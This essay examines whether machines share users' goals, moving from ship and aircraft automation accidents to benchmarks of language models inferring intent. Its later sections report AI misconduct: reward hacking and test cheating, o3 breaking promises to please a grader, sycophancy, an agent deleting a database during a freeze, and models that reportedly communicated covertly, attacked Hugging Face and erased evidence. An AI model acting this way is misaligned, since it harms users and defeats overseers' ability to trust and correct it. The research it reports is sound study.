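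The officers relied heavily on the screen in the last few hours before the grounding. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and didn't confirm by eye which buoy it was. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one. Lookouts reported red lights to the next officer on watch, who did nothing. He never saw the second buoy but told the master he had, because the display showed the ship on her route. When a lookout then reported blue and white water straight ahead, he again did nothing. The depth alarm could have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

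This case fits the automation paradox well. The NTSB report quotes the autopilot manufacturer's own manual, which warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The report also shows that inattention was only part of the problem, because the officers checked their position every hour but their checks could not have revealed this error.

### Air France 447: a handover at 35,000 feet

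Sloman and Fernbach call Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, a perfect example of the automation paradox. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand.

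The co-pilot at the controls kept raising the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Some of the BEA's findings support Sloman and Fernbach. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or handling unreliable speed readings there. The one at the controls may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. Its computers normally prevented stalls, but it lost that protection when the speed readings failed. The crew were still paying attention, though. They had changed course to avoid bad weather two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot took the controls as soon as it did.

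The accident is harder to describe as a machine's failure to share a goal, because the autopilot had been holding the height and speed that the crew wanted until it disconnected. The failure was mainly in the handover. The flight computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message on the crew's fault display reported this. The display listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and gave a maximum speed. That may have encouraged the co-pilot to fear flying too fast when the danger was flying too slowly.

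The stall warning was even more misleading. The computers were designed to reject the readings it depended on whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. During the fall, lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, could therefore make the readings valid again and set off the warning. On at least two occasions, the co-pilot seems to have reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

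One part of the automation, the flight director, may have been pursuing the wrong goal. It displays bars that show a pilot how to move the nose to follow a selected path. The bars disappeared along with the speed readings and later came back without anyone switching them on. When they reappeared four seconds before the long stall warning began, their target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the co-pilot may have followed them because he believed they would keep him at cruising height. The mode display showed the change, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. Airbus's procedure for unreliable speed called for switching the flight director off, but the crew never started it.

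The two co-pilots also failed to share their intentions with each other. The one at the controls never said what flight path he was aiming for, and his colleague could not easily see how he was moving the stick. When his colleague told him to descend, he agreed, but the aircraft kept climbing. Both men were capable of shared intentionality in Sloman and Fernbach's sense, but that ability was not enough when they were under stress, with a confusing display and a blaring alarm.

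### What a team player has to do

A good human colleague who handed over the controls would say why. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues ask what a machine would need in order to work with people in this way. They set out four requirements for joint activity:

- The parties make a basic compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together and to keep their coordination from breaking down.
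- Each can predict reasonably well what the others will do.
- Each can redirect the others when priorities change, and will respond when they do the same.
- They maintain common ground, and repair it when they find that their beliefs have come apart.

The ten challenges turn these into demands on software. For instance, a machine should make its status and intentions obvious, recognise those of its human partners, help direct their attention and be able to negotiate goals. Klein and colleagues described a research programme and did not test whether a machine that met these demands would prevent accidents.

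Their account does help explain why the crews had so much to do. When two people work together, either can notice a misunderstanding and raise it. If a machine can't detect that it has misinterpreted the situation, or can't make that clear, the human has to notice alone, using displays that the same machine controls. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers could have found the error only by checking other sources, and nothing on the console suggested that they should.

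An autopilot that could signal confusion would not have helped on Air Inter 148, because a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute was a valid instruction. To detect the mistake, the autopilot would have needed some record of what the crew was trying to do. The captain had mentioned the 3.3-degree slope aloud in his briefing, so a colleague who had listened could have noticed the contradiction. His co-pilot was in a position to do that, but he was busy with the approach path.

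### Do people check better in experiments?

Accident reports can't show how often people miss such errors, since investigators study only the cases that ended badly. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this by having students perform a simplified flying task with gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention, and they knew it was very reliable but not perfect.

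When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Both errors are forms of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Like the crews, the students had the correct information in front of them, though they were not professional pilots and had nothing at stake.

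A follow-up, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), tested two possible remedies. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no better at catching events that the aid had missed. This makes some sense, because a trained person can check a recommendation, but nothing prompts her to check when the aid misses an event. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error.

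Someone checking a language model's answer may have only the model's explanation to judge it by. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people factual questions along with a model's responses, and varied what the responses contained. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources gave them something to check besides the model's own reasoning, as Loran-C could have for the ship's officers.

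Expertise and training don't remove the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who got unaltered advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

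Both of these recent studies used wrong answers to questions that had a right one. A model that has misunderstood what someone wants may give her an accurate answer, with sources that confirm it. Checking those sources won't reveal the misunderstanding, because they don't contain her purpose. She will find nothing wrong unless she compares the answer with what she was trying to accomplish.

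## Can language models work out what a user wants?

If a model worked out a user's purpose at the start, she wouldn't have to check every answer against it. A basic route planner can't do this because it receives only an address. A language model receives sentences, in which people reveal a lot about their aims, often without meaning to. Someone who asks for a polite way to tell her landlord that the boiler is *still* broken has complained before, wants a repair, and would rather not start a quarrel.

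### How training could teach a model about goals

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Much of that text shows people pursuing goals, such as forum posts asking for help and the replies to them. A model that has learned why people ask when a pharmacy closes will predict the replies better than one that hasn't. Nobody has to write these reasons down as rules, whereas the Toronto group had to list the goals a railway passenger might have.

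Developers usually then train the model on human ratings. People compare replies to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Raters presumably prefer replies that serve the user's purpose, so this training should reward the model for working out what that purpose is.

But rating single replies may also teach a model to guess. Suppose a request has two plausible meanings, and seven people in ten intend the first. A model that assumes the first meaning and answers pleases seven raters in ten. A model that asks which meaning they intend could please all ten one turn later, but a rater who sees only the first reply sees a question instead of an answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that early guessing is therefore a rational strategy for a model trained to be helpful.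 This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models in different ways.

Current models are very capable when the aim is clear and someone can check the result. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has found that they can complete increasingly long tasks. Much less is known about how well models do when users leave their aim unstated, change it, or need help expressing it.

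### Questions about beliefs

Psychologists use short stories to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one, a girl puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone else moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where the girl will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because she doesn't know the marble has moved. Researchers give language models similar tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

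Models have passed many of these tests. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) caution that the results depend on how the tester words the task, and that a good score doesn't show that a model can reason reliably about social situations over a long interaction. A model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions, then fail to apply it consistently or to revise it when new evidence arrives.

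The tests also make the task easier by asking directly about the user's belief. Suppose the driver asks for directions to a pharmacy that usually closes at six, but its website says that it closed at five today. A model asked what she believes can easily answer that she thinks the pharmacy is still open. If she asks only for directions, the model has to notice on its own that she is mistaken and that this matters, so it could answer the first question correctly and still direct her to a closed pharmacy.

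### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A listener who isn't sure what someone wants can ask. Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared how often people and models do this. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises their results as showing that models ask for clarification less often than people and take little initiative in establishing common ground.

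*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a user reveals a request a little at a time. The researchers took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems, and broke each one into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the user wants to know how long he needs to get to 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the broken-up version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the facts one message at a time. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers as soon as it can will already have said three hours.

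Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the instructions in three forms:

- With the original instruction in one message, the strongest models scored above 90 per cent on many of the tasks.
- With all the pieces as a list in one message, the models did about 95 per cent as well as with the original, so the rewording did little harm.
- With one piece per message, scores fell by an average of 39 per cent.

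On their best runs, the models could often still do the task and scored only 16 per cent lower, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models filled in missing details with assumptions, offered complete solutions too early, and kept relying on them after the user added new facts. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better.

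Another language model played the user in these conversations. When the model being tested gave a wrong answer, the simulated user went on to the next fact without objecting, whereas many people would have said that the snowballs were melting. But it always supplied everything the model needed by the end, which real users often don't. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse.

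The problem persisted in newer models. Liu and colleagues repeated four of the six tasks with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 fell from about 91 per cent to 49, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 95 to 61. They describe success as the product of two abilities, working out the request and carrying it out:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | aim) × P(aim | conversation)

The sum covers every aim the user might have. If GPT-5.2 successfully carries out a clear request 91 per cent of the time, and its skill doesn't change during the conversation, then a score of 49 means it was working on the right request only about 53 per cent of the time.

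To test this explanation, a second model rewrote each conversation as one complete request before the first model answered it. GPT-5.2 then scored 73 per cent. Rewriting raised the older GPT-4o-mini's score from 54 to 74, while a memory system that stored facts from the conversation raised it only to 57. This suggests that much of the loss came from failing to put the request together, rather than from forgetting facts or lacking skill. However, the rewriting model had learned from examples of the same test, so it may have learned how this simulated user expresses itself.

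Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That is often true with real users, but it doesn't explain these results. The simulated user had supplied all the necessary information by the end, which is why the rewriting could work.

More recent results suggest that large losses aren't inevitable. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on questions that required combining several facts, with documents available to search. Answer quality fell by about 12 per cent on average when the questions were split into pieces and the search used the whole conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest on both whole and split questions, but splitting them still lowered its score by 5.4 points out of 100. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, though its results varied nearly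 twice as much from run to run.

Models also do worse on later questions in ordinary conversations, but the reason is less clear. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 to 59 out of 100 after the first answer. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75 per cent of opening requests and 69 per cent of second follow-ups. The later questions may have been harder, and the ToolTurns judge couldn't see some of the evidence from earlier turns, so neither drop measures how much the conversation itself contributed.

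### Preferences that users only hint at

A user may never state her preferences directly, even over several messages. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with a simulated traveller who hinted at what she wanted. For example, a traveller who preferred direct flights might say that her schedule is tight and she likes to minimise transit time. She gave such hints when the model asked about the relevant part of the trip, or after several turns without progress.

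The model then had to choose among flights, hotels, restaurants and so on. For each part of the trip, a typical list contained one best option, three other acceptable ones, ten that violated a preference and five irrelevant ones. The model scored 1 for choosing the best option and 0.8 for choosing another acceptable one.

Of the 11 models, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences, but only 34 per cent of them. GPT-4o made the best choices, with an average score of 0.33. When models could suggest several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although it had uncovered only 15 per cent of the preferences. It seems to have gained mostly by suggesting more options, so a user may be satisfied even when the model has uncovered few of their preferences.

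All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A language model also played the traveller, and no human travel agent took the test, so the low scores may partly reflect how hard the hints were to draw out.

### Solving a puzzle with a person

Poelitz and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark tests whether a person and a model can build common ground in a task that neither could do alone. It adapts a puzzle from experiments on pairs of people. One partner, the Helper, sees a pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, some very similar, but can't see the pattern. The Helper has to describe the pieces well enough for the Worker to reproduce the pattern.

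Forty people did this with GPT-4.1 by text chat. Half were Helpers and half were Workers. Half of each group had a shared view, meaning the Helper received pictures of the Worker's board. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in different arrangements, which gave them a reason to develop shorthand such as "the spiral".

Earlier studies of human pairs gave the researchers clear expectations. With practice, people improve, agree on shorter names and need fewer corrections. When they can't see each other's work, they talk more to make up for it.

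Like human pairs, the pairs with GPT-4.1 solved more puzzles correctly with a shared view, but they got no more accurate over the four puzzles. Without the shared view, they didn't use significantly more words, and they asked fewer clarifying questions and made fewer corrections. They mostly accepted what their partner said, and human Workers often replied with just "ok" or "done".

The chat logs show some of the reasons. One person placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the person's progress, then gave the next instruction. That was true, but a human Helper could have asked what was on the board. Another person told GPT-4.1 to turn a cream piece 90 degrees, and had to repeat the correction when the piece came up in the next puzzle.

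People adapted to GPT-4.1 more than it adapted to them. It kept writing full descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", when a person would have written "the checkerboard". In the Worker role, it also mentioned the numbers that its software used for the pieces, and some people started using them too. The numbers became a kind of shared vocabulary, but people had to remember them or ask for them again.

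The experiment had no human pairs of its own, and some of the earlier studies used speech, so typing may explain part of the difference. People may also make less effort with a machine. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Corti and Gillespie, who found that people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI.

In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology companies, who described a similar imbalance. When a model misunderstood, its user usually had to find out what had gone wrong, supply the missing assumptions and redirect it. Many teams tried to prevent misunderstandings by asking the model to restate its assumptions first.

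### Does the model know when it is unsure?

GPT-4.1 may have failed to ask questions because it had no sign that anything was unclear, or it may have had such a sign and not used it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) investigated this by testing GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on replayed turns from the puzzle chats in which a person had told the model which piece to place.

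They measured GPT-4.1's confidence in two ways. The first was the probability the model gave to the piece number as it wrote it. This averaged 97 per cent, although only 53 per cent of its placements were right. For the second, they asked the model separately to divide its confidence among all the available pieces. It gave the chosen piece 55 per cent on average, which was very close to its actual accuracy.

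The separate answer was less useful for identifying wrong placements. Given one right and one wrong placement chosen at random, GPT-4.1 reported more confidence in the right one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Poelitz and colleagues then varied two sources of confusion. They first made the instructions more or less specific. The rate of wrong placements rose from 0 with the most specific instructions to 77 per cent with the vaguest. Reported uncertainty also rose, from about that of an even guess among four pieces to about that of an even guess among 16. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also became much more likely to hold off instead of placing a piece.

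Adding similar pieces to the board raised errors from 19 to 50 per cent but hardly changed reported uncertainty. The models often became confident in one of the similar pieces instead of dividing their confidence among them. They could usually detect a poor description, such as "the pink piece", but were much worse at detecting that a good description fitted two pieces.

The models rarely asked for clarification in either case. When the puzzle came as an image, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5 per cent of the original instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.2 per cent. GPT-5 timed its questions fairly well, asking twice as often on turns where the original Worker had chosen wrongly as on turns where the Worker had chosen correctly. Models haven't simply learned to ask more with each release, since GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but asked less often, even though about a third of its placements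 were wrong.

Theory-of-mind tests can miss the gap between reporting uncertainty and acting on it. When a researcher asked, the model could report uncertainty about which piece the person meant, but it usually placed a piece anyway when the person gave an instruction.

The second half of the study tested whether people could catch the mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded chats and asked them to take the role of the Helper and say whether they would accept the placement. Only about 36 per cent of the placements were right. Each person saw one of five versions.

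| What the person saw | Accepted wrong placements | Accepted right placements |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus doubt added to about half of the wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| The description, plus doubt added when the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

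People who saw only the original messages couldn't tell at all whether the model had understood correctly. The messages often repeated the user's own words, much as ELIZA's replies did, which made it seem that the model had understood.

An exact description helped a lot because people could compare the piece with the one they wanted. Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them to wrong placements. They helped much less when they were based on the model's own uncertainty. About 69 per cent of those fell on wrong placements, but 64 per cent of all placements were wrong, so random expressions of doubt would have been almost as accurate. The ones based on the model's uncertainty also led people to reject some correct placements.

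So a model that says "I'm not sure" more often won't necessarily be more helpful. Researchers have had some success training models to ask more useful questions, but these results suggest that models also need to get better at judging when to ask.

### Standards that go without saying

Nobody in the puzzle chats had to guess what the task was for. At work, many requirements go unstated because people in the trade take them for granted. A programmer who reports a bug wants it fixed, but she also expects the rest of the program to keep working and the new code to follow the project's conventions.

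For a long time, tests of coding agents checked little more than whether the code worked. METR (2026) studied changes that had passed such a test, written by agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and found that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, wouldn't accept about half of them. METR doesn't treat this as a basic limit on what the agents can do, because a human developer would normally get comments and a chance to revise.

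*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the coding company Cognition built around the maintainer's decision. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, explains the grading in a later version. An agent receives a project and a description of one problem. The graders run hidden tests on its solution and apply criteria that maintainers wrote, including whether the solution breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

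A low overall score doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood what the maintainer wanted or lacked the skill to provide it. Failing to find the bug shows a lack of skill, but an agent that fixes it in a style the project never uses has probably missed part of the aim, since the surrounding code shows how the maintainers work.

Other failures are just as hard to classify. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, revised programs over eight turns as the requirements grew. Depending on the model, something that had worked broke in 40 to 73 per cent of the tasks. Users rarely think to say that a new feature shouldn't break the old ones. The models may not have treated this as part of the request, or they may have tried to preserve the old features and made mistakes. If researchers added the requirement to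 the instructions and most of the failures disappeared, the models had probably missed what users wanted, but if the failures continued, lack of skill would be the more likely cause.

Models may be getting better at identifying unstated limits. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as more likely to stay within limits that users set or that the situation implies. Staying within limits takes more than inferring them, because a model can correctly infer what a user wants and still act against it.

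### The three drives again

Sloman and Fernbach complained that a navigation device doesn't take the long way to a driver's parents' house, choose the road by the lake at sunset or suggest staying home when traffic is bad. A current language model can do all of these with the right context. If the driver says she is dreading lunch with her parents and wouldn't mind missing the first half hour, a model can easily suggest a slower road, and perhaps a stop for flowers as an excuse for being late.

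Sloman and Fernbach allowed that a machine could do such things, but thought that someone would have to program each one. A language model can make this suggestion without a rule about reluctant visits to parents. It can combine what it has learned about families, excuses and roads, even in a case its developers never considered. This greatly weakens that step in their argument, although making a good suggestion isn't the same as sharing the driver's goal.

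The three cases differ in what a model would have to find out:

- **Arriving late.** The missing fact is in the driver's head. Without it, a model has to go by what most people want, and most people want to arrive on time. Liu and colleagues' point about missing information applies here, because no amount of reasoning about the address will reveal how she feels about lunch.
- **The lake road.** A model connected to maps and a weather service can know when the sun sets, whether the sky is clear and how long the detour takes. It doesn't know whether she has time or cares about sunsets, but it can ask one short question.
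- **Staying home.** Traffic data shows how bad the journey will be but not how much it matters. If she is returning a library book, a model can suggest going tomorrow. If she needs medicine, it should look for another way to get it.

Human helpers have the same problem when they lack the same facts. The experts who secretly watched people's screens for the Lumière project were often unsure what those people wanted. A taxi driver given only the parents' address will also take the fastest road, and few passengers would say he had failed to understand them. Her brother would do better because he has been to those lunches.

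## Does a model that can state the user's goal also pursue it?

A model can infer what a user wants and still base its choices on something else, as a swindler does. If it infers that a driver dreads lunch with her parents, that helps her only if it then picks the slower road. The clearest evidence that models can infer a goal without pursuing it comes from programming, where researchers can read every step an agent took.

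Suppose a program takes 60 seconds to run and a programmer asks an agent to make it faster. A separate script times the program and reports the result. The agent could find a better method and bring the time down to 20 seconds. It could also edit the timing script so that it always reports a hundredth of a second. If she then asks whether this was what she wanted, the agent may correctly answer that it wasn't, because she wanted a faster program. It can infer her goal, but it hasn't adopted it. (Whether a machine could also be committed to her goal is a separate question.)

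This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Training can directly produce it. Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. An automatic grader assigns the scores. If the grader checks only the reported time, the edited timer looks 2,000 times better than the real improvement, so training makes the model more likely to edit timers. The model may still be able to state what programmers want, but this training doesn't reward it for acting accordingly.

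### What METR found in 2025

In June 2025, METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that it had found models cheating on tests of their abilities. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems such as speeding up a training script. On a larger and more varied set of software tasks, it cheated in less than 1 per cent of runs. One likely reason is that models working on RE-Bench could see how the grader would score them.

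When METR asked models about this behaviour, the models acknowledged that it didn't match what the user intended and disavowed cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that the cause was misalignment, because the models knew users wouldn't want this and did it anyway. A separate set of tests, *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, also found that o3 was the most prone of five models to such behaviour, and that it often behaved this way even when the instructions forbade it.

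METR also tried rewording a request. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

| Instruction added to the request | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| To stick to methods that whoever designed the task probably had in mind | 95% |
| Not to cheat | 80% |
| Not to reward hack | 70% |
| To take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the script to fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

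These figures are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 runs per wording. If the samples were that small, the differences between the rows could easily be chance. The high rate in every row is harder to attribute to chance. Even with the last wording, which included an explanation of why a real improvement mattered and a trick would be useless, most runs contained a trick.

### Newer models

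Cheating can now make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

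The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while staying within set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, ranging from 8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls these figures lower bounds, because the language model that searched the records for cheating may have missed some. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often.

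Some models do well without cheating. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one in 13.9 per cent of its runs. But Rogero notes that models that don't cheat on the standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

Difficulty matters in other studies too. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models difficult problems from large open-source projects, after removing the published solutions from their reach. Nearly every model looked for a solution anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, and mostly on the hardest problems. Gui's definition of cheating probably catches some innocent behaviour, because it includes some searches through installed software that a programmer might make for honest reasons. Still, METR's *Progress Report*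 (2026) describes a similar pattern in the most capable internal models at four AI companies. On hard tasks, these agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to have finished.

A user who tries out an agent on easy tasks may never see it cheat, because on those tasks doing what she wants is also the simplest way to score well.

### Setting the grader against everyone else

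A good grader rewards what users and developers want, so a model that pursues their goals and one that pursues the grader's approval normally behave alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked as follows:

1. They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. Some said that OpenAI's grader rewarded one thing, and others said that another party wanted the opposite.
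2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, so that it would absorb the claims as it absorbs facts from other text.
3. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two parties had swapped preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but the model might have disbelieved it or suspected a test. The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like the same thing, and do it for the users' sake.

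The first experiments used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in one training run. Later versions sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When two of these other parties conflicted with each other, the models' choices changed much less over training. The increase in siding with the grader was an average over 14 coding tests. Of the four tests the team examined most closely, two showed a clear increase and two showed mixed results.

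They then tried a conflict over honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
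|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke far fewer promises in the second case, whereas a model that followed its developers would have broken more. Before it learned anything from the documents, it already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing therefore hardly changed its behaviour, while believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep most of its promises.

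All these versions came from a run that trained o3's capabilities, without safety training. The results show what such training can produce, but we can't infer from them how often the o3 that OpenAI released would have sided with a grader. Safety training might remove the tendency, but Højmark and colleagues worry that it might instead teach the model what graders reward in particular situations. The two outcomes would look the same as long as a grader was watching.

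The evidence about users is also weaker than the evidence about developers. The honesty test involved a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and users appeared only in the conflicts over style. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one each to please the grader, the leadership and users. The method correctly identified the first two, but the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. They attribute this to weak training. That may be right, but it means the check did not confirm that the method works for users, the party that matters most to whether a model adopts its user's goal.

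### When the user is the grader

Someone who shows a chatbot her business plan wants the business to succeed, but she would also like to hear that the plan is good. A model that praises a bad plan gives her the approval she wants but hurts the business's chances. This is called sycophancy, and training on human ratings can encourage it because raters enjoy approval too.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The models did so even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better,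 trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

If a model edits the timer instead of speeding up the program, the program is still slow, so the programmer has a good chance of noticing. Sycophancy is harder for a user to detect because she is pleased with the result. It can also come from misreading her goal. Someone who describes a quarrel late at night may want comfort more than advice, and a model that offers comfort may have understood her perfectly. But if a user says that she is meeting investors tomorrow and needs to hear every weakness in her plan, the model can't blame flattery on a misread goal.

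### A deleted database and an attack on another company

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway. It then told him that it had panicked and that he couldn't get the data back, but he was able to restore it.

Lemkin's instruction was clear, so the agent is unlikely to have misread it. The agent also gained nothing obvious by deleting the data, which makes a competing goal unlikely. A plain error seems the best explanation. The agent may have tried to fix an imagined fault and lost track of the freeze, much as models lose track of requests that arrive over several messages. Its claim that it panicked is poor evidence of why it deleted the data, particularly since it was wrong about whether he could recover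 it.

The behavior of OpenAI's models a year later is hard to explain as an error. According to Rogero, models in training spent more than two months exploiting an internal software management system. They first used it to pass messages to each other, and later exploited it with an administrator's powers. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It closed the gaps and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate. Soon they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to find a way to cheat on their assigned tests.

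Breaking into another company takes many steps, and these all seem to have served the same end. It is hard to see how models that could plan such an attack could think their developers wanted one, even if they took "get the answers" to be the assignment. It seems the models could have inferred what their developers wanted but didn't adopt it as their goal. Rogero argues that OpenAI also made the problem worse by training the models while their exploits were succeeding, which would reinforce the exploits.

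### Separating the explanations

Most cases are less clear than the attack on Hugging Face, and some apparent cheating may come from ambiguous instructions. In its tests, AISI tells a model to hack one system and leave others alone, and the model could honestly misjudge which systems are off limits. METR says that the wording of a task can affect how much cheating it sees. But ambiguity is a poor explanation for the runs in which METR explicitly asked the model not to cheat.

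What a model says afterwards can suggest that it understood the user's goal better or worse than it did while working. If asked about an edited timer, a model would probably say the edit was wrong, whoever had made it. That answer shows that it can infer the goal when asked, but not that the goal influenced its actions. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-4.1 showed a similar gap between reporting doubt and acting on it. AISI found that models often didn't admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They might have misunderstood the rules, or only described their own behaviour poorly.

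The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, although AISI found that models often didn't mention the cheating there. In some cases, a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Concealment is also evidence, because an agent that thought its method was acceptable would have little reason to hide it. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software for a task and added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its result.

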